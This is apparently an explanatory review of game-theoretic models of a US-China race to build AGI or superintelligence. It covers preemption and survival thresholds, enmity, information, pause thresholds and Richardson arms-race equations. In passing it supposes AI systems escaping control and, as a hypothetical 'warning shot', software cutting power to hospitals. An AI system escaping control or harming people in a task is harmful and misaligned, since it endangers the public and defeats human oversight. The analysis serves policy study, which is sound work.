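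With illustrative values of *I* = 1, π = 0.8, *S* = 0 and *D* = 20, the preemption threshold is 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and the survival threshold is (1 + 0.2 × 20) / 0.8 = 6.25. If AGI is worth 4, the leader's payoff is 3.2 − 4 − 1 = −1.8 and the follower's is −4. A country that expects its rival to deploy therefore does better by deploying first, even though it expects to lose 1.8.

If *D* is 100 instead of 20, the leader gets −17.8 and the follower gets −20. Both are much worse off, but leading is still better by 2.2. The survival threshold rises to 26.25 while the preemption threshold stays at 1.25. Tan concludes that a larger catastrophe widens the suicide region without deterring anyone.

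Better safety research almost closes the suicide region. Tan assumes that π rises with the time spent on research, quickly at first and then more slowly. With *D* at 20, raising π from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the survival threshold from 6.25 to about 2.1, but the preemption threshold only from 1.25 to about 1.05. AGI is then safe enough to be worth deploying at nearly any value that would start a race.

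These payoffs and thresholds follow from the model's assumptions and are the same as in the first draft, *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025). Two of the statements that Tan derives from them need correcting. First, both drafts include *V* in the condition for a suicide region to exist, but neither threshold depends on *V*. The correct condition, when the follower's share is below one half, is that *D* exceeds *SI* / [(1 − 2*S*)(1 − π)]. If the winner takes everything, any positive *D* is enough. Second, the 2026 draft measures the region's size as the lower threshold minus the upper one, which gives a negative number that falls as *D* rises. The correct width is the upper threshold minus the lower one, which grows with *D*, as Tan claims.

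His equations understate the pressure he describes in words. In a version of the argument for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he writes that states will race because they consider certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse than a high risk of catastrophe. But with *S* = 0, a follower whose rival deploys aligned AGI gets a payoff of zero, meaning it misses the prize but loses nothing it already had. If domination by the rival lowered that payoff to −1, the preemption threshold would fall from 1.25 to 0.25. At −2, the threshold would be below zero, so a country would deploy AGI of no value to itself just to stop its rival from deploying first.

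### The side that thinks itself safer

The ruin terms cancel because both countries' systems have the same chance of being aligned. Tan also considers a country that believes its own system is safer. This country has an additional reason to lead, because it expects the whole world to face a greater chance of ruin if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this added incentive the "saviour premium" and calculates it as *D* multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of being aligned.

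Suppose the United States thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being aligned and a Chinese one has 75%. With *D* at 20, the saviour premium is 20 × 0.05 = 1, which offsets the whole cost of deployment and lowers the preemption threshold from 1.25 to zero. If the United States puts the Chinese chance at 70%, the threshold is −1.25. A larger catastrophe now lowers the threshold considerably, so, perversely, the government most worried about ruin has the most reason to hurry.

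Tan sees this reasoning in the AI industry. He cites Dario Amodei's argument that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence safety standards, and Elon Musk's decision to found xAI as a counterweight to competitors he considered misaligned. The United States and China could each likewise trust its own safety work more than the other's. At least one of them would be wrong, but both would rush, leaving less time for that work.

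The premium also works in reverse, which Tan does not explore. A country that puts its own chance of success at 75% and its rival's at 80% would lead only if AGI was worth more than about 2.7. If *D* rose to 100, that threshold would rise to 8. A greater catastrophe therefore gives this country more reason to let its rival go first. The effect may be rare in practice, because governments seldom admit to being less careful than their rivals.

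The same goes for unequal exposure to an accident. If the leader would lose 25 from ruin and the follower 20, because the escaped system would damage the leader's country first, the preemption threshold in the original example would double to 2.5. Only the part of the loss that both countries share cancels out. Tan acknowledges that equal losses are a simplification.

### Does the danger really cancel out?

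Tan compares leading with following a rival that deploys anyway, but he doesn't compare deploying with both countries waiting. The RAND table contains both comparisons. In the column where China accelerates, *c* is in both US payoffs and cancels, as *D* does in Tan's comparison. In the column where China chooses baseline, only the payoff for accelerating includes *c*, so it doesn't cancel and the danger can deter the US from accelerating.

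Tan's model can include the missing comparison too. Suppose each country gets zero if both wait. If both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being the leader, and only the leader incurs *I*. The table gives one country's payoffs at four values of AGI, using the earlier illustrative numbers with *D* back at 20.

| Value of AGI | Deploy while the rival waits | Both try to deploy | Wait while the rival deploys | Type of game |
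|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.2 | −4.1 | −4 | Waiting is best whatever the rival does |
| 4 | −1.8 | −2.9 | −4 | Coordination game |
| 8 | 1.4 | −1.3 | −4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15 | 7 | 1.5 | −4 | Racing is best whatever the rival does, and both gain |

The game changes at 1.25, 6.25 and 11.25. The first two are Tan's preemption and survival thresholds. The third is his threshold for a "social planner", who would deploy only if the two countries' combined payoff was positive and so counts the loss from ruin twice.

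The suicide region, between 1.25 and 6.25, is exactly the range in which the countries play a coordination game. If AGI is worth 4 and the rival waits, a country gets zero by waiting and −1.8 by deploying, so both countries can wait in equilibrium. Raising *D* to 100 moves the upper end of the region to 26.25, so the games in which AGI is worth 8 or 15 also become coordination games. Tan is right that a larger catastrophe widens the region in which countries might race at an expected loss. But in the added cases both countries could also hold back, whereas before, at least one would have wanted to deploy even if the other waited.

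His comparison with nuclear deterrence depends on the same choice. Tan argues that a more destructive nuclear war makes a first strike less attractive, whereas a more destructive AGI does not make deployment less attractive. When *S* is zero, his threshold for a nuclear strike has the same formula as his survival threshold for AGI. But in the nuclear case he assigns waiting a value of zero, because he assumes that the threat of retaliation keeps the rival waiting too, while in the AGI case he assumes that the rival deploys. One reason to treat the cases differently is that a country that has lost the race to AGI may be unable to retaliate. Still, the contrast comes from his assumptions about the rival's behavior, which determine how the size of the disaster affects the decision.

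Tan defends his assumption in the 2026 draft, which discusses the RAND model. He says that Abraham and colleagues describe countries deciding whether to start a race, while he describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". If true, this would justify leaving out mutual waiting, but it is a claim about how the two governments behave, which the equations cannot establish. It is not clear that China is racing to superintelligence, and a government that is racing only out of fear of its rival might stop if the fear went away.

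The economic models of preemption that Tan builds on offer a better defence. Suppose both countries expect the value of AGI to pass 6.25 next year, when each would want to deploy even if the other waited. Whoever deployed second would get −4, so it would be better to deploy slightly early, when AGI was worth 6 and the leader got −0.2. The rival can work this out too, and would go earlier still. The reasoning continues until AGI is worth 1.25, where leading and following both give −4, so neither country gains by going first.

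If this argument holds, two countries that could safely wait will race now because they expect to race later. The argument requires both to be confident that the value of AGI will rise enough, and that no agreement or improvement in safety will come first. Tan does not work through it himself. His model includes an equation for how the value of AGI changes over time, but he compares the payoffs at a single moment and leaves the value of waiting to future research. His result is best read as a warning about countries that no longer expect each other to hold back.

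### How large the danger has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's post on the forum LessWrong, starts from the comparison that Tan omits. In its model, neither country has to build ASI, and both get zero if neither does. A country that builds alone either wins a prize or loses control of its ASI, which dooms everyone. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system matters.

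Let *p* be the chance that the builder loses control, and suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. If China pauses, the United States gains by building only if (1 − *p*) × 1 > *p* × 9, so *p* must be below 10%. Above 10%, mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If doom is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 1%. In general, the threshold is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of doom.

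The post answers a commentator, Hunter Ash, who thought that restraint could make sense only if the chance of doom was well above 50%. Ash argued that building an uncontrollable AGI, unlike building a nuclear weapon, is the same act as "firing" it. He also argued that if a rival secretly built one and it turned out to be aligned, a country that had held back would have no way to respond. In this model, his 50% figure is correct only if doom is no worse than winning is good. One reader of the post suggested that some leaders might weigh the two almost equally, for instance if they hoped ASI would let them live almost forever.

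Ash's worry about losing to a secret project is still important, but it doesn't change the 10% threshold. A country that builds while its rival pauses cannot lose the race, so whether mutual restraint is an equilibrium doesn't depend on how bad losing would be. But the worse losing would be, the more a country must trust its rival to pause before it pauses itself. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20%, winning is worth 1 and doom is worth −9. If losing the race is worth −1, a country should pause when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will do the same. If losing is worth −3, it needs to be about 62% confident.

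This is a large part of the disagreement between people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma and people who call it a trust problem. Katzke and Futerman call it a "trust dilemma" because they think the shared dangers make mutual restraint better than racing alone. Someone who accepts their view of the dangers but has no confidence in Beijing or Washington will still recommend racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, also moves from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China towards a trust problem. It finds that adding shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

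If the loser's system is also dangerous, racing stops being a good response even to a rival that is racing. The LessWrong post assumes that the first ASI can stop any later one, so a second builder adds no danger. In a reply to a reader, the author accepts that relaxing this assumption could leave mutual restraint as the only equilibrium across a range of risks. If losing is as bad as winning is good, joining a race improves a country's expected position by (1 − *p*) times the prize. But joining also adds a second system, which causes doom only if the first stays under control, the second escapes and the first fails to contain it.

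Suppose the first system can never contain the second, and doom is again nine times as bad as winning is good. A country should stay out of the race whenever the risk of losing control is above one ninth, or about 11%, even if it is certain that its rival will build. If the first system contains the second half the time, the threshold rises to about 22%. If containment always works, racing remains the best reply at any level of risk. These numbers are illustrative, but the argument that a country must race if its rival races depends heavily on whether the winner can prevent the loser's accident.

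### Warning shots

Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not do much to slow the race unless it led governments to change what each side stood to gain or lose. Many people hope that such a "warning shot" would frighten governments into cooperating before a fatal disaster occurred. His examples include an autonomous trading system that crashes financial markets, software that cuts off power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid, and someone using an openly available model to make a new pathogen. A limited disaster might raise governments' estimate of *D*, but *D* cancels out. The disaster could even speed up a country that thought itself safer than its rival, by increasing the saviour premium.

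Tan's prediction follows if each country is certain that the other will deploy. In the RAND example, though, a warning shot that raised *c* from 1 to 3 would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Before the warning shot, the United States would accelerate even if it trusted China completely. Afterwards, it would hold back if it was at least 53% confident that China would too. If the warning shot were a public accident, it might also raise that confidence, because each government would know that the other had seen it. The warning shot would not be enough by itself to prevent a race, because mutual acceleration would still be an equilibrium.

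A warning shot would probably also change π, the chance that AGI is aligned. This matters even if the rival is certain to deploy, because the winner gets its prize only if alignment succeeds. In Tan's example, lowering π from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the preemption threshold from 1.25 to 2, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the threshold to 10. A country that valued AGI at 4 and put the chance of alignment at 10% would not deploy, even to get ahead of a rival. Tegmark's claim that self-interest would stop both countries therefore depends on failure being very likely. Making failure worse does not have the same effect in Tan's model.

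The effect would also depend on whose failure the governments thought it was. Suppose an accident in China leads Washington to lower its estimate of Chinese safety from 80% to 70% but keep its estimate of American safety at 80%. With *D* at 20, the US preemption threshold falls from 1.25 to −1.25, making the United States more eager to deploy. If Washington lowers both estimates to 70%, the threshold rises slightly, to about 1.4. Officials in the country that escaped the accident would be strongly tempted to lower only their estimate of the other country's safety, especially if their own companies were telling them that they could never have such an accident.

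## Allowing for a leader, a laggard and uncertainty

In the models so far, both countries start from the same position. Real rivals differ in computing power, talent and money, and neither can be sure how much progress those resources will bring. How much a country can gain by cutting corners on safety depends on whether it is ahead or behind, and on whether it knows which.

### Capability, safety and enmity

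*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that many later authors have extended. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

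Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who succeeds, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own below *s* − Δ. Overtaking therefore gives the laggard a payoff of almost *s* − Δ, while staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. Staying behind is at least as good if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*.

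If the leader is ahead by 0.3 and the two sides are bitter enemies (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would prefer a roughly 20% chance of success to losing, which is worth nothing to it. If enmity is 0.5, the laggard has more to lose from a disaster, so the leader can choose a safety level of 0.6. The leader wins in both cases, but the risk of being overtaken determines how dangerous its AI is.

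Sharing the prize has the same effect as reducing enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to companies that promise part of their winnings to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and everyone values those causes as much as winning, effective enmity halves. The bitter enemies in the example would then behave like the milder ones, and the leader's safety level would double to 0.6.

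### Knowing more about a rival

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or all teams know every team's capability. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, so a higher μ means capability matters more and cutting corners matters less. The values are illustrative.

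| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0% | 50% | 30% |

The race is safest when no team knows anyone's strength, including its own. A small cut in safety then seldom changes who wins, but it always adds danger when the team would have won anyway. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this situation, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

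When each team knows only its own strength, weak teams take risks, but a reckless team wins only if its rival is also weak. If teams also know each other's strength, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong. When μ is large, two teams are more likely to be close in strength than to both be weak, so it is more dangerous for teams to know each other's strength than to know only their own.

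In the table, public knowledge is much more dangerous than private knowledge only when enmity is extreme, although the result is well known as a warning against openness. A government with an enmity of 1 would be indifferent between a safe victory by its rival and a catastrophe. At an enmity of one third, the difference almost disappears when μ is 2, and public knowledge is much safer when μ is 1.

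In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A better score raises a state's chance of winning, and a parameter *m*, the "decisiveness" of the race, determines by how much. A weaker state can easily win by luck when *m* is low, but when *m* is very high, the state with the better score wins even if its lead is tiny. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

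Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information can make a race safer or more dangerous, because states that learn they are far apart may compete less, while states that learn they are close may drop their precautions. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. They conclude that openness improves safety early in a race, when nobody knows which approach will work, and reduces it near the end.

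They illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They illustrate the danger of openness with Sputnik, also launched in 1957, which started the space race by showing publicly that the rivals were close. These cases show that both effects are possible, but they are a weak test of the model. In the missile case, for example, the Americans were reacting to a bluff as well as to a lack of information.

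Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that secrecy is harmful when rivals can respond to each other over time. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a shared disaster. In one equilibrium, the leader slows down while the follower catches up, and then both keep pace with safety research. But if capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint therefore lasts only if capabilities stay hidden for a short enough time. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profit, but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

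These findings are compatible because they concern knowledge of different things. A country that learns how strong its rival is may panic if the two are close, whereas one that can see what its rival is doing can wait, because it will notice if the rival starts to race. Unfortunately, an inspection that reveals whether a rival is cheating will usually also reveal how strong it is.

### The variables in Roussel's model

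Roussel and colleagues ask when a moratorium on ASI would be in each country's own interest. Their May 2026 preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, keeps Armstrong and colleagues' trade-off between safety and speed but allows only two choices, pausing or racing. Pausing gives a country a safety level of 1 and racing gives it 0.85, so a country that races and finishes first has a 15% chance of losing control of its ASI. Governments might well accept that risk. Rendall and colleagues think that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind a rival.

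Four quantities describe the rest of the situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard, and is 0 at parity.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 1 − *W*.
- The cost of loss of control, *C*, falls on both countries, so each gets −*C* if it happens.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how far the stronger country can count on winning.

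If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is given by a "contest function":

*P* = 1 / [1 + exp(−Δ/σ)]

The laggard's chance of winning is 1 − *P*. A country that races while its rival pauses shifts the gap in its own favor by 1 − *s*, or 0.15. With σ at 0.1, racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 82% if the two start level. At a gap of 0.1, the leader wins 73% of the time if both make the same choice, 92% if only the leader races and 38% if only the laggard does.

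In Roussel and colleagues' model, σ measures how much luck affects who wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, but the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100%, so one of them always builds it. σ is the inverse of Emery-Xu and colleagues' decisiveness, *m*, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to an *m* of 10.

*C* measures how much worse loss of control is than losing the race safely. It does not compare loss of control with life today, because the model has no outcome in which nobody builds ASI. When *W* is 1, losing safely is worth 0, so a *C* of 2 means that the gap between losing safely and loss of control is twice the gap between winning and losing safely. A government that thought subordination to its rival was almost as bad as extinction would have a *C* close to 0.

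*C* and *W* together determine the equivalent of enmity in the older model. On a scale where winning is worth 1 and disaster 0, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*), so enmity is *W*/(1 + *C*). For example, a *W* of 1 and a *C* of 2 give an enmity of one third.

### Four thresholds and four worlds

Each country has two thresholds. Above its "cooperation threshold", *C* is high enough for the country to pause if its rival pauses. Above its "unilateral break threshold", *C* is high enough for it to pause even if its rival races. Let *Q* be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let *B* be (1 − *s*)/σ. The thresholds are:

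Cooperation: *C* = [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *Q* − 1

Unilateral break: *C* = [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × [exp(*B*) − 1] × *Q* − 1

With *s* = 0.85, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, *B* is 1.5, and the thresholds are about 5.18*Q* − 1 and 19.73*Q* − 1. At parity *Q* is one half for both countries, so the thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. As the gap grows, *Q* falls for the leader and rises for the laggard.

| Gap | Leader's cooperation threshold | Laggard's cooperation threshold | Leader's break threshold | Laggard's break threshold | World when *C* = 2 |
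|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 1.59 | 8.86 | 8.86 | Trust |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 2.79 | 4.31 | 13.42 | Preemption |
| 0.2 | −0.38 | 3.56 | 1.35 | 16.38 | Subversion |
| 0.3 | −0.75 | 3.93 | −0.06 | 17.79 | Subversion |

Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. In Trust, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, as in the coordination games described earlier. In Preemption, only a mutual race is stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

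Three of these worlds can arise when *C* = 2. The next table shows how by giving each country's average payoff, with all the other values unchanged.

| | Either country, gap 0 | Leader, gap 0.1 | Laggard, gap 0.1 | Leader, gap 0.3 | Laggard, gap 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| It races alone | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Both race | 0.13 | 0.32 | −0.07 | 0.51 | −0.26 |
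| Its rival races alone | −0.06 | 0.19 | −0.20 | 0.76 | −0.29 |

At parity, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, because each country does best by matching its rival. If the rival pauses, a country gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.45 by racing. If the rival races, it gets 0.13 by racing and −0.06 by pausing.

At a gap of 0.1, the leader would still prefer to pause if the laggard paused too. But the laggard gets 0.34 by racing alone and only 0.27 from a mutual pause, because it would probably lose a careful contest. Once the laggard races, the leader does better by racing too, getting 0.32 instead of 0.19. Both end up worse off than if they had both paused, and the laggard has an expected payoff of −0.07.

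At a gap of 0.3, the leader is so far ahead that its payoff against a racing laggard is 0.76 if it pauses and only 0.51 if it races. Its break threshold is slightly negative, so it would pause even if loss of control were no worse than losing the race. The laggard still races because it has little to lose. It wins 18% of the time, and 15% of those wins end in a loss of control, so the total risk is 2.7%.

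The leader might offer the laggard benefits for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### A small lead can be worse than parity

When *C* is 2, the countries are in Trust if the gap is below about 0.03, in Preemption between 0.03 and 0.17, and in Subversion above that. The risk of losing control is therefore highest when the lead is small. It is 15% in the mutual race, compared with 2.7% at a gap of 0.3 and zero at parity if the countries trust each other.

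Roussel and colleagues write that Preemption "is dominant at near-parity" and that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when the countries are neck and neck. Their formulas support this only in part. A mutual race is the only stable outcome for *C* below 1.59 at exact parity, and for *C* up to 3.10 at a gap of about 0.13. The claim about Preemption is therefore right if "near-parity" means a small lead, but wrong if it means that parity itself is the worst position. The leader's temptation to abandon a mutual pause does peak at parity, but the laggard's keeps growing with the gap.

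The lead has the opposite effect when losing control would be worse. With *C* at 5, the countries are in Trust at parity but in Safe Harmony at a gap of 0.1. At that gap, the laggard is too afraid of a catastrophe to race while the leader pauses, and the leader is confident enough to pause no matter what the laggard does, so a mutual race is no longer stable. Closing or widening the gap could therefore help or hurt, depending on how much the two governments fear losing control.

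*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of leaders and laggards, also finds that the laggard's behaviour depends on hostility. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't deploy risky technology unless it catches up. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this line of work, a larger gap raises the risk between bitter enemies and lowers it between milder ones.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between "Safe" and "Unsafe" development. An unsafe move advanced a player by 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a higher immediate payoff, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. Both preregistered hypotheses failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60%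 to 90% made no significant difference, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

When Fernández Domingos and Han explored the data further, they found that players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but the effect was barely significant in the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant when they left out each player's first move (*p* = 0.113). The rival's last move was a stronger predictor, with players clearly more likely to choose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. Each player's risk was also private, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would treat a shared danger, and no direct evidence about governments.

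### Luck and the size of the prize

A smaller winner's advantage makes restraint easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds at parity fall from 1.59 to 0.81 and from 8.86 to 5.91. At a gap of 0.1, a *C* of 2 then gives Trust instead of a mutual race.

More luck further weakens the reason to race. If σ rises from 0.1 to 0.2, a country that races alone at parity has a 68% chance of winning instead of 82%. The thresholds at parity fall to 0.76 and 2.16, and at a gap of 0.1, a *C* of 2 gives Safe Harmony.

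But uncertainty may shrink as the race goes on. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the atomic bomb as an example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results openly. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the British and American governments had become much more confident that a bomb was possible. If σ falls to 0.05 in Roussel and colleagues' model, the cooperation threshold at parity rises to 2.17. Two countries with a *C* of 2 that could have trusted each other earlier would then be in Preemption, even though they feared a catastrophe just as much as before.

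### Small cuts in safety

Trust exists partly because the model has no option between complete safety and a 15% risk. Roussel and colleagues defend this by saying that governments choose between coarse policies. They suggest that future work add a third option, in which a country continues development with more attention to safety.

Such an option could break the mutual pause. Suppose *C* is 2, the countries are at parity and one of them secretly lowers its safety level from 1 to 0.95. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62%, and its average payoff rises from 0.50 to 0.53. Lowering its safety level to 0.85 would have reduced its average payoff to 0.45. So a country that would never abandon the pause openly would still gain by cheating a little.

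Its rival has the same incentive, and each country's cut gives the other a reason to cut further. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same contest function but let states choose any safety level, and they find a single equilibrium when capabilities are public. With these numbers, both countries choose a safety level of 0.6, which means a 40% chance of losing control and an average payoff of −0.5 each. This outcome is far worse than the mutual race in Roussel and colleagues' version. Complete safety on both sides is stable at parity only if *C* is at least 4. Below that level, a pause would have to prevent small violations as well as large ones.

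### What a pause means

The safe choice in Roussel and colleagues' model is careful development, although they call it a moratorium. A country that "pauses" can still win. If both countries pause, one of them builds a perfectly safe ASI, and if only one pauses at parity, it finishes first 18% of the time. The model assumes that enough care removes the risk completely.

A very high *C* makes pausing the best choice whatever the rival does. Suppose the countries are at parity and the rival races. If the other country also races, the risk of losing control is 15% and its chance of winning safely is 42.5%. If it pauses, the risk falls to 12.3%, because it sometimes wins and its ASI is safe, but its chance of winning safely falls to 18.2%. Pausing therefore reduces its chance of winning safely by 24.3 percentage points and the risk of losing control by 2.7 points, which is worthwhile if *C* is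 above 8.86.

In the main model by Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, a country that holds back alone avoids none of the damage. As in Tan's model, the danger therefore cancels out of the comparison between racing and holding back, so no amount of damage makes holding back the best reply to a racing rival.

The *C* terms would cancel again under a real moratorium, in which a country that pauses stops work and a country that races alone is certain to finish. With *W* at 1, pausing against a racing rival gives −0.15*C*, and racing against one gives 0.85 times the chance of winning, minus 0.15*C*. Racing is better for any *C*, so Safe Harmony and Subversion disappear.

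A mutual moratorium can still be stable in this version if the countries value it enough. A country that races alone gets 0.85 − 0.15*C*. The moratorium is therefore stable when *C* is above 2.33 if each country considers a world without ASI half as good as winning, or above 5.67 if each considers it no better than losing safely. The capability gap no longer affects these thresholds, because a laggard that accepts the moratorium is not agreeing to lose a careful race. The laggard may therefore prefer a complete stop to a slower race, while the leader has more to give up.

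### If the loser carries on

Roussel and colleagues also assume that the race ends when the first country succeeds, so only the winner's safety level matters. They acknowledge that the losing country might still build its own ASI. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the follower instead continues after the leader finishes, until it reaches the same milestone, and accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's full rate.

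The effect on restraint depends on how the loser's system adds to the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. The alternative is to treat the loser's system as a separate risk, which adds to the risk from the winner's system unless the winner can contain it.

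The table applies both ideas to Roussel and colleagues' model at parity, with *s* = 0.85, *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. A country that pauses still develops ASI safely. In the last row, both countries always finish and the two risks are independent.

| How the loser's system counts | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral break threshold | World when *C* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.59 | 8.86 | Trust |
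| Half of an average safety level | 3.42 | 3.42 | Preemption |
| A separate risk that nobody can contain | 1.30 | 1.62 | Safe Harmony |

With averaging, a country that races alone causes a 7.5% risk instead of 12.3%, because its rival's care counts for half. Cheating on a mutual pause is therefore less dangerous, and the threshold for cooperation more than doubles. With separate risks, a second racer raises the chance of a loss of control from 15% to 27.75%, so a country has good reason to stay careful even if its rival doesn't.

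The same is true for unequal countries. If the risks are separate and nobody can contain an escaped system, a *C* of 2 also gives Safe Harmony at gaps of 0.1 and 0.3. The laggard's risky project continues even if the leader finishes first, so its system can still escape. The laggard would have much less reason to hold back if it expected the winner to shut its project down.

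## Tracing how the race escalates over time

In most of the models so far, each country chooses only once, but real governments watch each other and adjust. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of moves, with ASI becoming more likely over time, would be more realistic than their single choice. Arms race theorists have modelled such a sequence as a chain of reactions that nobody plans, while game theorists model it as a decision that the players face repeatedly.

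### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, began at that time to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives his arms race model as a pair:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Let *x* be the American level of arms and *y* the Chinese level. The left side of each equation is the rate at which that level rises, and the right side has three terms:

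- Reaction (*k* and *l*) is how much faster a country arms for each unit of arms its rival has.
- Fatigue (*a* and *b*) is how strongly a country's own arms hold back further increases, because they are expensive to keep up.
- Grievance (*g* and *h*) covers every motive that doesn't depend on the rival's arms. It is negative if a country is content.

If Chinese arms stay fixed, American arms stop rising when *ax* = *ky* + *g*. Each extra unit of Chinese arms therefore eventually adds *k*/*a* units to the American level, and each extra American unit likewise adds *l*/*b* units to the Chinese level. After a full round of reactions, an extra unit on one side has led to *kl*/(*ab*) further units on the same side. The race settles down if *ab* is greater than *kl*, because each round then adds less than the one before, and it escalates without limit if *ab* is less than *kl*.

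The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive this condition. Let *X* and *Y* be the distances of the two levels from the point where both equations equal zero. The grievance terms drop out, which leaves d*X*/d*t* = *kY* − *aX* and d*Y*/d*t* = *lX* − *bY*. The solutions grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy λ² + (*a* + *b*)λ + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. The two roots are real, with sum −(*a* + *b*) and product *ab* − *kl*. Every disturbance dies away only if both roots are negative, which requires *ab* to be greater than *kl*.

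The next table gives two examples. In both, *k* and *l* are 0.5, *g* and *h* are 1, and each country starts with no arms.

| Period | Level on each side if *a* = *b* = 0.8 | Level on each side if *a* = *b* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 17.2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 63.9 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 536 |

When fatigue is 0.8, *ab* is 0.64, which is greater than *kl* at 0.25, so each side settles at about 3.3. When fatigue is 0.4, *ab* is 0.16, which is less than *kl*, so the race grows without limit. After the early periods, each level doubles about every seven periods.

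The condition depends on the product *ab*, so strong fatigue in one country can stop a runaway race. If *a* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.8, *ab* is 0.32 and the race settles, but at about 18.6 for the United States and 12.9 for China.

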